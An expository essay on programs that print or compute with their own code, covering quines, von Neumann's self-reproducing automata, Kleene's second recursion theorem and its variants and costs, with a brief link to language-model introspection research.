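# Programs that print their own code or their own run: what computability theory says about self-modelling

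## Programs, runs and what it means to model oneself

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems step-by-step procedures can and cannot solve. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church founded it in 1935 and 1936, first by giving "algorithm" an exact mathematical definition. *Computation Theory* (Dawar, 2023), a set of Cambridge lecture notes, recounts how they then treated algorithms as data on which other algorithms can act. This makes it possible for a program to work on a description of itself. Logicians have since built programs that print their own text and programs that print a record of their own first steps, and they have proved that no program can have certain other kinds of self-knowledge. More recently, researchers have begun to ask related questions of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

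An old worry about self-modelling is that it leads to an infinite regress. A complete description of a system must describe everything in it. If the system contains that description, the description must describe itself, including the description of itself inside it, and so on.

The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this worry in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, an essay in the Gifford Archives. He imagined surveyors levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it a map of England that is exact down to the smallest marking. The map is itself one of the markings on the surface of England, so it must contain a smaller map of itself, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the surveyors would have failed to draw an exact map.

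Royce granted that nobody could physically draw the perfect map, but he did not think this made it absurd, because the endless nesting follows intelligibly from a single plan. He connected the nesting with the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition of infinity. Dedekind called a collection infinite when its members can be paired one to one with the members of a proper part of it, meaning a part that leaves something out. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because each number can be paired with its double, whereas five apples cannot be paired one to one with four of them.

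A program is a finite text, and at any moment of its run it has stored only finitely many digits. By Dedekind's definition, only an infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a proper part of itself. If a self-description must match its object piece by piece, as Royce's map does, then this definition seems to rule out self-description by any machine. The difficulty arises for both the program's text and its run. A program that quoted its whole text would be longer than that text. If a program recorded everything it did, it would also have to record each act of recording, and would fall further behind with each line.

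All this assumes that the description sits inside the system and copies it piece by piece. John Case, a computer scientist, drops the first assumption in the University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference*. He pictures a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror, sees its own program in the reflection and copies it onto a board. Because the board is outside the robot, the copy need not contain a copy of itself, and the robot gets a complete low-level self-model with no regress. But the robot needs the mirror, and to see how a program manages without one, we have to define more exactly what a program is and what it does.

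### A program of three lines

Several models of a computer would serve equally well. The one below is the unlimited register machine, which Nigel Cutland used in his textbook *Computability* (1980) and which Li (2014) sets out in *Computability Theory II*, a set of lecture slides. The machine has a row of registers R1, R2, R3 and so on, each of which holds a natural number. It obeys four kinds of instruction:

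- Z(n) sets register n to zero.
- S(n) adds 1 to register n.
- T(m, n) copies register m into register n.
- J(m, n, q) compares registers m and n. If they are equal, the machine jumps to instruction q; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

The inputs go into the first registers, and all the others start at zero. The machine begins with instruction 1 and stops when the instruction it should execute next does not exist. Its output is whatever R1 then holds.

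Here is a program, which we can call P:

```
1.  J(1, 2, 4)
2.  S(2)
3.  J(1, 1, 1)
```

Line 1 compares the two inputs. If they are equal, the machine jumps to line 4, which doesn't exist, so it stops. If they differ, line 2 adds 1 to R2. Line 3 compares R1 with itself, which is always equal, so the machine goes back to line 1. P therefore counts upwards in R2 until it reaches the number in R1.

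Those three lines are P's *code*, the finite text that specifies the program. P's *run* on a given input is the sequence of steps the machine takes when it executes P on that input. A *configuration* is the complete state of the machine at one moment, consisting of the contents of the registers and the number of the next instruction. A *trace* records the configurations in order, for a whole run or for its first part. The whole trace of P on inputs 2 and 0 is as follows.

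| Steps taken | Next instruction | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 (none, so the machine stops) | 2 | 2 |

The machine stops after seven steps with output 2. If the inputs had been 1,000 and 0, the code would still have three lines, but the trace would have 3,002. Each configuration determines the next, so the code and the input together determine the entire run. But someone who has the three lines of code still has to work through the steps, or find a clever argument, to learn what the machine will be doing at step 2,000.

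If P starts with inputs 0 and 1, R2 is already larger than R1 and can only grow, so the two never become equal and the machine never stops. The trace, with the next instruction written first in each entry, begins (1; 0, 1), (2; 0, 1), (3; 0, 2), (1; 0, 2) and has no last entry. P therefore computes a *partial function*. Its value is x when the second input y is no larger than x, and otherwise it has no value. A *total function* has a value for every input.

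### Programs that take programs as input

Registers hold numbers, so a program can work on other programs only if they are encoded as numbers. Cutland's method, which Li (2014) outlines in *Computability Theory VII*, numbers each instruction and then combines the list of numbers into one. Dawar does the same for a slightly different register machine, using a scheme simple enough to work by hand. It encodes a pair of numbers x and y as 2ˣ(2y + 1), and a list by pairing its first item with the number for the rest of the list.

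His example, 786,432, equals 2¹⁸ × 3, so the first item is 18 and the rest of the list is coded as 1, which stands for a list with the single item 0. The item 18 decodes to an instruction to take 1 from register 0 and repeat, or to go to line 2 once the register is empty. The item 0 means "halt". So 786,432 is the code of a two-line program. In this scheme, every natural number is the code of exactly one program.

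A *universal program* takes the code of any program together with an input, and carries out that program's run. Dawar's version keeps the code in one register, the simulated machine's memory (packed into a single number) in a second, and the number of the next instruction in a third. It repeatedly looks up the next instruction, unpacks it, carries it out on the simulated memory and updates the instruction number. If it were given the code of P (in a numbering that suits P's machine) and the inputs 2 and 0, the code register would stay the same while the other two, which hold the configuration, went through the eight rows of the table.

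If P never stops on some input, the universal program never stops on it either. Adding a counter that stops the universal program after k simulated steps fixes this. The bounded version always halts, and it can list the opening configurations of any program on any input. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, calls a universal program a self-interpreter, as programmers do. It can be given its own code, but someone has to supply that code, so it is in the same position as Case's robot with its mirror.

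The last tool is *specialisation*, which builds one of a program's inputs into its code. To fix the second input of P at 1, write S(2) at the front and raise every jump target by one:

```
1.  S(2)
2.  J(1, 2, 5)
3.  S(2)
4.  J(1, 1, 2)
```

The new program takes a single input, x. R2 starts at zero, line 1 turns it into 1, and the rest is P. Fixing the second input at 5 requires five copies of S(2) and jump targets raised by five. This only involves editing text, without running P. The s-m-n theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, states that such editing is itself computable, meaning that one program can do it for every program and every value. In Jones's version, which is closer to modern programming, the specialiser deletes the command that reads the input and inserts a line that assigns the chosen value.

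Fixing an input can change what sort of function a program computes. With the second input fixed at 0, P computes a total function that returns x. With it fixed at 1, the function is partial because it has no value at x = 0.

Specialisation can fix an input at any number, including the code of a program, but applying it directly does not put a program's own code inside it. Fixing P's second input at the number that codes P produces a new, longer program that contains the code of P, not its own. Doing the same to the new program produces a third, which contains the code of the second. Each program in the series contains only its predecessor's code, so the regress of Royce's maps recurs in arithmetic. Kleene's second recursion theorem, whose proof uses specialisation less directly, shows that a program can nevertheless compute with its own code.

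### Three things to know about oneself

"A program that models itself" is too loose a phrase to test. What would the program have to hold?

A program that models itself might hold its own code. P's code is three lines long and stays the same whatever the input. Royce's worry then becomes whether a finite text can produce the whole of itself without containing a second complete copy.

A program might hold a finite part of its own run, such as its first hundred configurations on the input it has received. The bounded universal program can compute these configurations from the program's code and input. But when a program reports on its own run, the reporting is part of that run. The question is whether a program can correctly record steps that include making the record.

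A program might also contain a fact about its whole run, such as that it halts or that its output is 2. Such a fact can depend on infinitely many configurations. None of the first million configurations of P on inputs 0 and 1 contains the information that P will never stop, but a one-line argument shows it, since R2 starts above R1 and only grows. No such argument works in general, because Turing and Church showed that no program correctly decides, for every program and every input, whether the run will halt. Facts about whole runs are often available in particular cases, but it is difficult to say which ones, and to whom.

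We can use these differences to compare the machines in the following sections, from the self-printing program to language models. For each machine, we ask whether it obtains its code, a finite part of its run or facts about its whole run, and how. A machine that obtains one of these may not obtain the others. For example, a program with its complete code in a register has the same information as a person with a printout of the code, who may still not know whether the program will ever stop.

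### "We turn now to psychology!"

Cutland remarks on two self-modelling programs in his chapter on the second recursion theorem. A self-reproducing program prints its own code. A "totally introspective" program halts on every input and prints the opening part of the trace of its own run, up to a number of steps set by a total computable function. On the scale above, the first program models its code and the second models a finite part of its run.

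Cutland was presumably joking about psychology when he used the word "introspective" for a program that prints its own run. On 3 November 1982, two years after his textbook came out, Charles Wetherell posted *Introspective Programs* to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Wetherell used the word for a program that prints exactly its own source text, and he ruled out tricks such as finding the file on the computer and printing that. Cutland called this kind of program self-reproducing. The same adjective was therefore in use for two different achievements, printing one's code and printing one's run.

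In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) take from Cutland the idea of a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps. They then extend "introspection" to something more demanding, a system's capacity to simulate its own processing well enough to find and correct its faults. A claim that a system "introspects" could therefore have either meaning. Zhang and colleagues make clear that they mean a computational capacity, not self-awareness in the everyday sense.

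The other mental words in this subject also have technical meanings here. A program "knows" its code if its registers come to hold that code at some point in the run and later instructions can use it. It "models" its run if it holds a correct record of configurations from that run, or a correct statement about them, and it "introspects" if it arrives at such a record or statement about itself. These are relations between texts, numbers and steps. Even a one-line program can "know" its code in this sense, and none of these relations implies anything about experience.

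## A program that prints its own code

The obvious way to make a program print a text is to quote it. In Python, a widely used programming language, `print('hello')` prints the word hello. By this method, a program that prints its own code would be a `print` command with its own text between the quotation marks, and no such program exists. The command, the brackets and the quotation marks take up nine characters, so a program that quotes n characters is at least n + 9 characters long and prints only n of them. It doesn't help to quote the longer program:

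```
print('hello')
print('print(\'hello\')')
```

The second line prints the first, and a third could print the second, but every program in the series is longer than its output, so none prints its own code. The series that specialisation produced had the same flaw.

A *quine* is a program that takes no input and prints exactly its own code without reading it from outside. The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in 1979 after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had studied sentences such as this one: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The same seven words appear first as a quotation and then in use, and a quine similarly uses a quoted part of its code twice.

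### Two lines of Python

The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives this quine:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

Line 1 stores a piece of text, which programmers call a string, under the name `s`. Line 2 prints the result of `s % s`. The `%` operator treats the string on its left as a template and puts whatever stands on its right into the template's gap. Here the same string stands on both sides, so the template goes into its own gap. Python works through it from left to right:

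| Piece of the template | What appears in the output |
|---|---|
| `s = ` | the same characters |
| `%r` | the whole string, in quotation marks, with its line break written as `\n` |
| `\n` | a line break |
| `print(s ` | the same characters |
| `%%` | a single `%` |
| ` s)` | the same characters |

The gap is `%r`, which writes a value the way a programmer would have to type it in code. The template contains the other percent sign twice because a single one would open a second gap. The first two rows of the table produce line 1 of the program, and the last three produce line 2.

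Counting characters shows how this program avoids the trap of the `print` command. The string has 20 characters, counting `\n` as the one line break it stands for. In the output, the two characters `%r` become 23 and the two characters `%%` become one, which gives 20 − 2 + 23 − 2 + 1 = 40. The program is also 40 characters long, including the break between its lines. (Python's `print` adds a line break at the end, so the file must end with one too.) Royce's map had to contain a complete smaller map, but the program can print all of its code from a string half as long. The string contains line 2 in a slightly altered form, the first few characters of line 1, and a mark for where the string itself belongs.

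### The same construction on a tape

Python's `%r` makes it much easier to write a program that prints its own code, but it isn't necessary. A Turing machine has no built-in equivalent. It reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, following a finite table of rules. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* shows how to build a self-printing Turing machine from two parts, A and B.

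Part A erases the tape and prints one fixed text, the code of B. Part B takes whatever text it finds on the tape, works out the code of a machine that would print that text, and writes this code in front of the text. The whole machine runs A and then B:

1. A prints the code of B.
2. B reads this text and works out the code of the machine that prints it, which is A.
3. B writes the code of A in front of the code of B. The tape now holds the code of the whole machine.

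This construction is not circular, because only A contains the other part's code. B is a general procedure that works on any text and contains nothing specific to A, so a programmer can finish B first and then write A to print B's code. When the machine runs, B recovers A's code from A's output.

B can do this because machines like A are so simple. Waterloo's version puts 01011 in front of a text by moving left one square at a time and writing the five symbols in reverse order. A machine called FindPrinter can easily produce the rules for such a machine from the text alone. Another machine, Concat, combines the codes of two machines into the code of one that runs the first and then the second. Where the first machine would halt, the combined machine must go to the starting state of the second, so putting the two codes side by side is not enough in general. Lawrence's shorter account skips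 this step.

Baldwin (2016), in material for a mathematics course, wrote the same machine as a script for MATLAB, a programming language for engineers:

```
tape = 'tape = [ q(tape), tape ]';
tape = [ q(tape), tape ]
```

The first line is A and the second is B. The function `q` turns a text into the command that stores that text, so `q(tape)` recreates the first line from the second.

The online lesson *Self-writing programs* uses a register machine whose registers hold strings of the symbols 1 and #. The lesson's central program, diag, takes a string x and returns a program that writes x into register R1 and then runs x as code. If diag is given its own code, it returns a program that writes diag's code into R1 and then runs diag on it. Since running diag on its own code produces this same program, the program outputs itself.

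In this language, the instruction that writes a 1 is two symbols long and the one that writes a # is three. The half of the program that writes out the code of diag is therefore two to three times as long as diag. The program takes 14,204 steps to run.

### Von Neumann's machine and its tape

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine like itself, and arrived at the same division into two parts. He presented a design in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, and began a longer manuscript in 1952 but never finished it. Arthur Burks edited both and completed the design for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which was published after von Neumann's death.

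Von Neumann's first design floats on a lake among an endless supply of loose parts, including switches, girders, and devices that cut and weld. Burks (1969) explains in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* that even the machine's tape is made of girders, with a protruding girder for a 1 and a missing one for a 0. The machine has three components. A constructor reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine from the parts on the lake. A copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it. A controller runs the other two in the right order.

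The machine reproduces when it is given a tape that describes its constructor, copier and controller, but not the tape itself. The copier copies the tape, the constructor builds a new constructor, copier and controller, and the controller attaches the copy to them. Burks's account puts construction before copying, but the order doesn't affect the result.

Von Neumann later moved the design to a grid of square cells. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. The machine builds a new machine by sending signals along an arm that changes distant cells one after another. It starts the new machine only at the end, because a half-built machine that was running could interfere with its own construction.

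We can now match the parts of the three machines.

| Role | Python quine | Turing machine | Von Neumann's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | the string `s` | the code of B, as printed by A | the description on the tape |
| Use that yields the active part | `%` writes out the template as line 2 | B leaves its own code on the tape | the constructor builds the three working parts |
| Use that yields the data | `%r` writes the string in quotation marks | B works out the code of A | the copier makes a second tape |

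Zhang and colleagues call the quine and the automaton isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. This fairly describes how the information flows, but the automaton produces a second machine that is already running, whereas a quine produces text that someone still has to run.

Both machines fail if they use their data in only one of the two ways. If von Neumann's machine could interpret its tape but not copy it, the new machine's tape would have to be built from the description. The description would then have to include the tape and the description on it, and Royce's regress would return. If the description left the tape out, the new machine would have no tape and could not reproduce. A machine that could only copy would produce tapes but no machines. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, see the double use of the description as the key to avoiding the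 paradox. A copier can duplicate a text of any length symbol by symbol, so the text needn't describe itself.

The Python quine breaks in the same ways. Without the copy of the string, it would print only `print(s % s)`, which fails when run because `s` is undefined. With only the copy, it would print line 1, which stores a string and prints nothing.

Where we edit the quine can affect whether the change appears in the program it prints. Python ignores the rest of a line after a #, unless the # is inside a string. If we add the comment `# hi` to the end of line 2 but leave the string alone, the program prints the original quine, without the comment. If we instead add the comment inside the string, after `print(s %% s)`, the output has the comment in both places and is itself a quine. If we delete `%r` from the string, the program stops with an error and prints no code.

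Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* reports that von Neumann thought self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to know what machines would need in order to evolve. According to Zhang and colleagues, his design allows for evolution because a machine can have a further part, beyond its three basic ones, that does some other job, and its descendants inherit changes to the description of that part. Damage to the description of the basic parts makes the descendants sterile.

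They also argue that such machines grow twice as fast, because every new function has to appear in both the working part and the description. This holds for the Python quine, where each character added to line 2 also has to go into the string. But it doesn't hold for every quine, because some store their data in compressed form and unpack it before printing.

### Machines written out in full

Kleene's recursion theorem implied that a self-printing Turing machine exists, but knowing that one exists doesn't give you its instructions. In 1963 C. Y. Lee and James Thatcher each published a paper on building such a machine. *Automaton introspection* cites these papers as *A Turing machine which prints its own code script* and *The construction of the self-describing Turing machine*, respectively. Thatcher used the logician Hao Wang's format, in which a Turing machine is a list of numbered instructions,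 much like P. One of Wang's instructions, which Lee also used, sends the machine to instruction n if the current tape square is marked.

In *Some small self-describing Turing machines*, Margenstern and Rogozhin (1998) report that Thatcher's self-describing machine had 2,532 instructions. They reduced this to between 206 and 275, depending on how they encoded machines as text. A machine has to write its own description in the chosen encoding, so it needs fewer instructions if the encoding is easy to write. None of these numbers is therefore an absolute measure of how complicated a machine must be to describe itself.

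Thatcher's work also loosened von Neumann's requirements. Freitas and Merkle credit him with showing that a machine can reproduce without a ready-made list of construction steps, as long as it can obtain a description of itself and turn this into actions. The description need not be in its memory at the start either. A self-describing Turing machine can write the description itself, and other machines get theirs by inspecting their own parts. Tarjan (2012) remarks in *Recursion Theorem* that a machine that produces its own description can be made self-reproducing by handing the description to a constructor.

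### What counts as cheating

Wetherell's rule against finding and printing the source file applies to quines in general. The one-line script `cat $0` prints its own file on many computers, but it isn't a quine, because the operating system supplies the text. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that a sheet of paper in a photocopier doesn't reproduce itself, because the scanner is not part of the sheet. The `%r` in the Python quine is allowed because it works on any string it receives and has no access to the program's file.

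The rules also exclude the empty program, whose code and output are both empty. In 1994 an empty file won a prize for the worst abuse of the rules in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition for deliberately obscure programs. In GW-BASIC, an old version of the BASIC language, typing "Syntax Error" makes the computer print "Syntax Error". In both cases the output matches the text even though the text doesn't construct anything.

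Burks had to exclude similar cases among self-reproducing automata. In a grid where a cell switches on whenever one of its neighbours is on, a single cell that is on "reproduces" in every direction. He therefore required a self-reproducing automaton to also be a Turing machine, so that it has some minimum complexity.

### The missing interpreter

The Python quine needs only 40 characters partly because it relies on the interpreter, the program that carries out Python code. Someone who had never seen Python couldn't work out from the printout what `%` does. One can therefore object that the quine describes only half of a system, since it doesn't print any of the interpreter. Similarly, von Neumann's tape describes neither the lake full of parts nor the rule that governs the 29 states, and Baldwin's script relies on `q` without printing its definition.

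An interpreter is also a program, so a larger quine, written in the language of the underlying machine, could include the interpreter and print it with the rest of its code. That quine would still need a processor to run it, and its printout would not include the processor's design. Printing the interpreter therefore changes what the printout leaves out, but something outside the text always has to execute it.

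The Python interpreter treats the quine like any other program and holds no information specific to it before the run. A script that prints its own file, by contrast, relies on an outside copy of its text. Everything specific to the quine is therefore in its 40 characters, and its printout is complete in the sense that matters for code, because it is the whole of the finite text that specifies the program for a given machine. If a complete description required more than this, no program would have one.

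This answer assumes that nobody has rigged the interpreter. Someone could design a language in which the single letter Q is a command to print Q. The program Q would be a quine, but an uninteresting one, because the designer built the answer into the language. Quines are interesting because they don't need this help. The construction works in every language that can print any text and compute whatever a Turing machine can.

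The objection is right that having the symbols of one's code is different from having an account of what they do. Case describes machine self-reference as a model of "perfect (low-level) self knowledge", and the qualifier "low-level" matters for a quine. Lawrence adds that the self-printing machine cannot read its own description and only behaves as if it could. The comment on line 2 showed this, because the program kept printing the old line 2 after it had been replaced. A quine prints its code correctly because a programmer made the string match the rest of the code, and nothing checks during the run that they still match.

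Even a correct printout of a program's code does not directly show what the program will do when it runs. Suppose we extend the quine so that, after printing, it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. We add the new lines both to the string and below it, so the program still prints its whole code. To know whether it ever stops, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that no such number exists.

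## A program that computes with its own code

A quine prints its code and does nothing else with it. A program could also measure its code, search it, compare it with an input or run a copy of it. Kleene's second recursion theorem covers all of these uses at once:

*For every computable function g(e, x), there is a program e that outputs g(e, x) on every input x.*

The letter e stands for a program's code and x for its ordinary input. We can choose g freely. For example, if g(e, x) is the length of e plus x, then some program adds its own length to any number it receives. The function g may be partial, and program e never halts on an input x for which g(e, x) has no value.

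Kleene stated and proved the theorem in two lines of a short note in 1938, according to *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010). When some of his students later asked how he had found it, he said he had just "fiddled around" with specialisation. Moschovakis thinks this may have been a joke, since Kleene may have known of similar results in the lambda calculus, Church's notation for functions. Kleene called his result "the recursion theorem". The logician Hartley Rogers suggested adding "second" in 1967 to distinguish it from another of Kleene's theorems.

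### The proof as text editing

The proof needs only specialisation, which fixes one input of a program inside its code. We write spec(p, v) for the program text we get by fixing the first input of program p at the value v. The programs below follow Jones, whose specialiser replaces the code that reads the first input with a line that assigns v to that input.

Suppose that g(e, x) is the length of e plus x. This program, which we can call G, computes g:

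```
read e, x
out := length(e) + x
write out
```

G measures whatever text someone gives it. To get a program that measures itself, we edit G twice. The first edit produces a program H:

```
read q, x
e := spec(q, q)
out := length(e) + x
write out
```

The specialiser is itself a program, and `spec(q, q)` stands for its instructions, which we paste in at this point. H takes the text of any program q, fixes q's first input at q's own text, and measures the result. For the other edit, we apply the specialiser to H and use the text of H as the value. This gives a program E:

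```
read x
q := 'the text of H'
e := spec(q, q)
out := length(e) + x
write out
```

In the real program, the quotation marks enclose the whole of H.

When E runs, its second line puts the text of H into q. The third line then fixes the first input of H at the text of H. We made the same edit to produce E, so the result is the text of E. The variable e now holds the code of the running program, and the fourth line adds the length of that code to x.

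The same argument takes four equations. G(e, x) means the output of G on inputs e and x, and similarly for the others.

| Equation | Reason |
|---|---|
| E(x) = H(H, x) | E is H with its first input fixed at the text of H |
| H(H, x) = G(spec(H, H), x) | H specialises its first input to itself and then does what G does |
| G(spec(H, H), x) = G(E, x) | spec(H, H) is E |
| G(E, x) = g(E, x) | G computes g |

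The argument never uses the fact that g measures length. We can replace the line containing `length(e)` with any other instructions that use e and x, and the same two edits produce a program that carries out those instructions on its own code. This proves the theorem for every computable g. Both edits are mechanical, so an algorithm can construct the matching E from any program G.

Specialising P to its own code failed earlier because the result was a longer program that contained P's code instead of its own. E likewise has the text of H between its quotation marks, not its own text, but H includes an instruction to repeat the edit, so E can work out its own text from H's.

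In Python, the template operator `%` can do the specialiser's work:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s %% s) + int(input()))'
print(len(s % s) + int(input()))
```

This program is 80 characters long, if the file doesn't end with a line break. If we type in 5, it prints 85.

To get a quine, we choose g(e, x) = e. The fourth line of E becomes `out := e`, so the program outputs its own text whatever its input. Its second line corresponds to part A of the self-printing Turing machine, and the lines after it correspond to part B.

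### Other things a program can do with its code

Let g(e, x) be 1 if x equals e, and 0 otherwise. Program e then recognises itself, in that it outputs 1 on its own code and 0 on every other input. Moss sets such a program as an exercise in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* and describes it, in quotation marks, as one that "knows itself". In another exercise, he asks for a program p that swaps places with its input. Given a program q, p outputs whatever q would output on p's code.

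In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, Case uses the theorem to show that a small program can decide membership in an enormous finite set. Take any computable function h, however fast it grows, and let g(e, x) be 1 if x is no larger than h(size of e), and 0 otherwise, where the size is the number of bits in the code. The resulting program answers 1 for exactly the numbers from 0 to h(size of e), so it decides a finite set with more than h(size of e) members. If h grows fast, the program is too small to store a table of them.

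The theorem also explains the word "recursion" in its name. A recursive definition refers to the thing it defines, as when we define the factorial of x as x times the factorial of x − 1. Neither a register machine nor a Turing machine has an instruction that means "call this program again". But we can let g(0) be handled separately and otherwise multiply x by the output of program e on x − 1:

- g(e, 0) = 1
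- g(e, x) = x · (the output of program e on x − 1), for x greater than 0

A universal program can compute this g. By Kleene's theorem, some program e outputs g(e, x) on input x, so e computes the factorial. Jones concludes that any language with specialisation and a universal program can express recursive definitions, even if nobody designed it to.

Some self-referential specifications barely constrain the program, however. If g(e, x) is the output of program e on x, then e only has to output whatever it outputs, which is true of every program. Jones notes that the construction in the proof still produces a program in this case, and that this program loops forever. The theorem guarantees a program that satisfies the equation, but if many programs satisfy it, we may not get the one we wanted.

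### Rogers's form

Rogers's version of the theorem applies to any total computable function f that turns the code of each program into the code of a program, possibly a different one.

*For every such f, there is a program n that behaves exactly as program f(n) does.*

Two programs behave in the same way if they compute the same partial function, meaning that on each input they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. When programs n and f(n) behave in the same way, mathematicians call n a fixed point of f. This name can mislead, because n and f(n) are usually different numbers and stand for different texts.

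For example, let f put the instruction T(1, 1) at the front of a register machine program and raise every jump target by one. The new instruction copies register 1 into itself, which changes nothing, so the new program behaves exactly as the original does. Every n is therefore a fixed point of f, even though f(n) never equals n because it is always one instruction longer.

Suppose instead that f makes a program add 1 to its output just before it halts. This changes the output of every program that halts, so the only fixed points of f are programs that never halt. They have no output to add 1 to, and f leaves their behaviour unchanged. More generally, every algorithm that edits programs leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

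Kleene's form concerns what a program outputs. The program's code e is data, and g can use any feature of it, including its length or its seventeenth symbol. Rogers's form concerns which program n behaves as, so n need not compute anything about its own text. For example, a program that never halts can satisfy the condition without ever holding a copy of its code.

Even so, each form follows from the other. The online lesson *The Recursion Theorem* derives Rogers's form from Kleene's. Given a transformation f, let g(e, x) be the output of program f(e) on input x. A universal program can compute g, so by Kleene's form there is a program n that outputs g(n, x) on every input x, which is also what program f(n) outputs. The lesson leaves the reverse direction as an exercise. Given a computable g, let G be a program that computes it, and let f(e) = spec(G, e). This f is total because fixing an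 input of G always produces a program. A fixed point n of f behaves like spec(G, n), so it outputs g(n, x) on input x.

We needed a universal program to run the program f(e) when we derived Rogers's form from Kleene's, but Jones points out that the proof of Kleene's form uses no universal program. He carries out that proof in TINY, a language with no loops or tests, in which it is impossible to write a universal program for all computations.

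### Systems where the theorem fails

In computability theory, a programming system is a way of numbering programs that gives every computable partial function at least one program and includes a universal program. Cutland's and Dawar's numberings are programming systems in this sense. Whether the second recursion theorem holds in a system depends on how the system assigns programs to functions.

The transformation f(n) = n + 1 is a good test. In Dawar's numbering, 0 codes the program with no instructions, and 1 codes the program that consists only of "halt". If we let a program with no instructions stop at once, both programs stop immediately and leave the registers unchanged. They compute the same function, so 0 is a fixed point of f.

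In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a system in which every computable partial function has exactly one program. Programs n and n + 1 therefore always compute different functions, so f(n) = n + 1 has no fixed point and Rogers's form fails. Kleene's form also fails. Let g(e, x) be the output of program e + 1 on x, which the universal program can compute. If some program e output g(e, x) on every input x, it would compute the same function as program e + 1, which is impossible in this system.

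Friedberg's system can compute everything that Python can. It lacks specialisation, since otherwise we could repeat the proof of Kleene's form. It would also be strange to program in, because nobody could add a comment or a useless instruction to a program. That would create a second program for the same function, and the system has only one program for each function.

A system in which the theorem fails can still contain some self-referential programs. Suppose that program 7 in Friedberg's system always outputs 0. If we swap the numbers 0 and 7, the system still has exactly one program for each function, and program 0 now outputs its own code, so it is a quine by coincidence. But for some uses of a program's code, the system has no program that uses its own code in that way.

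Moelius (2012), in *Characteristics of Minimal Effective Programming Systems*, studies an ordering of programming systems. One system lies below another if an algorithm can translate every program of the first into a program of the second that behaves the same way. Systems with specialisation are at the top, because we can translate a program from any other system by fixing its code as an input to a universal program for that system. Friedberg's system has nothing strictly below it, because if an algorithm translates another system into Friedberg's, we can also translate back. Given a Friedberg program, we translate the other system's programs one by one until the given program appears. It must appear eventually, since no other Friedberg program computes the same function.

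Most of the research on which systems allow self-reference comes from Case and his students. Case and Moelius define self-reference by a weak version of Kleene's theorem, which requires the program e to exist but doesn't require an algorithm that finds it. The stronger version, proved above for ordinary languages, also requires the algorithm.

Case's page at the University of Delaware describes a result from the doctoral work of his student James Royer about self-reference and "if-then-else", the construct that chooses between two programs. A system can have either one without the other. A system that has both can express every control structure, meaning every general way of making new programs out of old ones.

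Royer also proved a negative result about constructs like if-then-else, whose effect depends only on what their component programs compute, not on how those programs are written. No collection of such constructs picks out exactly the systems that have the stronger version of Kleene's theorem, or exactly those that have the weak version. This fits with the difference between outputs and behaviour. What a program does when it measures its own code depends on its text, so constructs that ignore the text are a poor guide to whether a system allows such programs.

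### What self-reference costs

Computing with its own code makes a program longer. E contains the instructions of G and of the specialiser twice, once as instructions that the machine carries out and once inside the quotation marks. This duplication matters less in memory than on paper. Jones stores programs as tree-shaped data, in which several variables can point to the same piece of text, and he notes that a printout may be considerably larger than the stored program.

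The program also takes longer to run, because it has to assemble its own text before it looks at its input. Jones measured this set-up in 1#, the register machine language in which we met the program diag. Moss, who designed the language, proves Kleene's theorem for it with diag instead of the specialiser. With Moss's construction, the set-up for a small program G took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, depending on implementation details. When Jones used Kleene's construction instead, the program ran about half as fast.

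These figures depend more on the language than on the theorem. A 1# machine reads and copies text one symbol at a time, and the construction scans several versions of the program. When Jones allowed the machine to copy a whole register in one step, Moss's construction ran roughly twice as fast. In TINY, a language devised by Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum, a program can copy a text by copying a pointer to it, and the set-up takes the same number of steps however long the text is.

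A program built in this way assembles a copy of its own code even if it has no use for it. If g(e, x) = x, Kleene's construction produces a program that assembles a complete copy of itself, then outputs x without using the copy. Bonfante avoided this waste by adding to the specialiser a simple optimiser that deletes instructions that have no effect on the output.

Case gives a general bound from a monograph he wrote with Royer. In any natural programming system with an efficient numbering, constructing e from a program p takes time proportional to the length of p. The running time of e is at most proportional to the length of p plus the running time of p on e and x. By this bound, self-reference takes little more time than reading the code once, provided that p itself runs quickly.

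That condition failed badly for the factorial. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues implemented the construction and found that the program took exponential time to compute the factorial of n, although an ordinary program needs only about n multiplications. The program interprets its own code to find the factorial of n − 1. That interpreted copy interprets another copy to find the factorial of n − 2, and so on through n levels, each of which multiplies the running time of the level inside it. Case's bound still holds, but the running time of p is enormous because it includes all of this interpretation.

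Jones and his colleagues solved the problem by adding to the language a symbol `*`, whose value is the text of the running program, and a command that lets the existing interpreter run a given program directly. The factorial then took linear time. The interpreter needs the program's text anyway to run it, so it can supply the text without extra work. However, every program in the language now had to run through the interpreter, which slowed them all down, and Jones calls the extension "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

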